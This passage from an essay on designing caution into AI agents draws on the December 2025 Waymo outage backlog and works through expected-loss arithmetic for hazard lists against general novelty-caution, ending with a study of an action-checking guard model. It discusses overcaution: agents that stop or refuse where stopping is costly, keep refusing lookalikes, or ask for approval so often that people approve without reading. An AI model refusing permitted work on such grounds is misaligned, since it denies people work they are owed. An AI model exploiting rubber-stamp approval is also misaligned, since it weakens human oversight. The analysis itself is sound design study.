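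Asking for help can also suddenly become slower when many ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights and disrupted cellular networks, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask the company's staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes the company as saying that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some stopped taxis also blocked others.

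The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that at least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the software did not appear to have failed. He thought the company was unable to help so many cars at once.

The cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights, so the hazard itself was not new, but it was unusual for so many cars to meet it at once. A company that staffs for a normal day will have too few people when something unusual happens to every car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that cars could lose contact with their helpers altogether in an earthquake or flood.

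The outage also shows a limit of the worked example, which assumed that refusing causes no loss. Stopping is a good response to uncertainty only where stopping is safe. If a stopped car causes a loss of 5, going ahead is better even when the chance of harm is 5%, because the expected loss from going ahead is 4.05.

### The argument from mismatch

People sometimes use evolutionary mismatch to argue that designers should build AI systems to be cautious toward the unfamiliar in general. They reason that a designer's list of hazards will be out of date for new ones, just as people's evolved fears are out of date for modern ones.

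The claim about people is weak, since people often fear modern hazards such as guns and nuclear power. The argument could still hold for machines, but it would need support from facts about machines.

Designers can also correct excessive caution much faster than natural selection can. Three days after the power failure, Waymo announced a change to its whole fleet. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that the update was meant to let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively".

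Quick updates make a narrow list much better in the worked example. Suppose the developer adds a hazard to the list the first time it does harm. On average, the agent gains 1 from each of 19 safe uses and then loses 100, for a net loss of 81. Without the update, it would lose an average of 4.05 per use indefinitely. But this calculation assumes that there is only one agent, that somebody notices the harm, and that the loss is recoverable. If 1,000 copies each use the new option once before the update arrives, about 50 of them will do harm, for a net loss of about 4,050.

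A tendency to sample unfamiliar berries can spread by natural selection even if it kills some of the animals that have it, as long as the others leave enough offspring. Surviving species therefore don't show how much caution is enough when even one disaster is unacceptable, which is a reason for more caution than animals show. Animals of one species also differ in how wary they are, so a new poison rarely kills them all, whereas copies of the same AI model share the same blind spots and may all make the same mistake.

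The best reason for general caution is that a new hazard may be one that no designer foresaw. Cohen and Hutter start from this point, arguing that it is infeasible to list every bad outcome in a complex environment. Updates can't help with the first occurrence, so they come too late if it is irreversible. This argument does not depend on evolution and would be just as strong if people's fears suited the modern world perfectly.

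A list of hazards can name outcomes instead of objects, for example by forbidding an agent to delete files permanently without permission. Such a rule covers many dangers that nobody thought of, but only if the agent can predict that its action will have the forbidden result. General caution has a similar weakness, since an agent that judges novelty by appearance would miss a new danger that looks familiar.

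### Combining the two

The two kinds of caution fail in different situations, which is the main reason to use both. General caution wears off with safe experience, so it handles rarely harmful hazards poorly. Suppose a hazard harms someone 2% of the time. Accepting it still loses 1.02 on average, but there is about a 16% chance of 92 safe cases in a row, after which an agent with general caution accepts it. If the hazard is on a list, the warning stays in place however many safe cases the agent has seen.

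The two systems can easily be combined badly, as in an agent that refuses whatever either would refuse. It gets 0 in every row of the table until things become familiar, and keeps refusing lookalikes after that. It is better to refuse outright only when there is good evidence of danger, and to ask about unfamiliar things and doubtful resemblances.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small model that checks each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user, or refuse. The researchers used two language models to label the training examples according to fourteen patterns, and checked the cases where the two disagreed. The small model did better than the models they compared it with, and it still performed well on a service they had left out of its training. That is some evidence that it can decide when to ask in a new setting. It is less clear how it would treat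 a danger that fits none of the fourteen patterns.

Two systems take more work to build and test than one, and their mistakes can add up. A guard that requests approval too often also tires the people who answer. If 10% of new things are hazards and each hazard does harm 5% of the time, someone who approved every request without reading it would see harm only about once in 200 requests.
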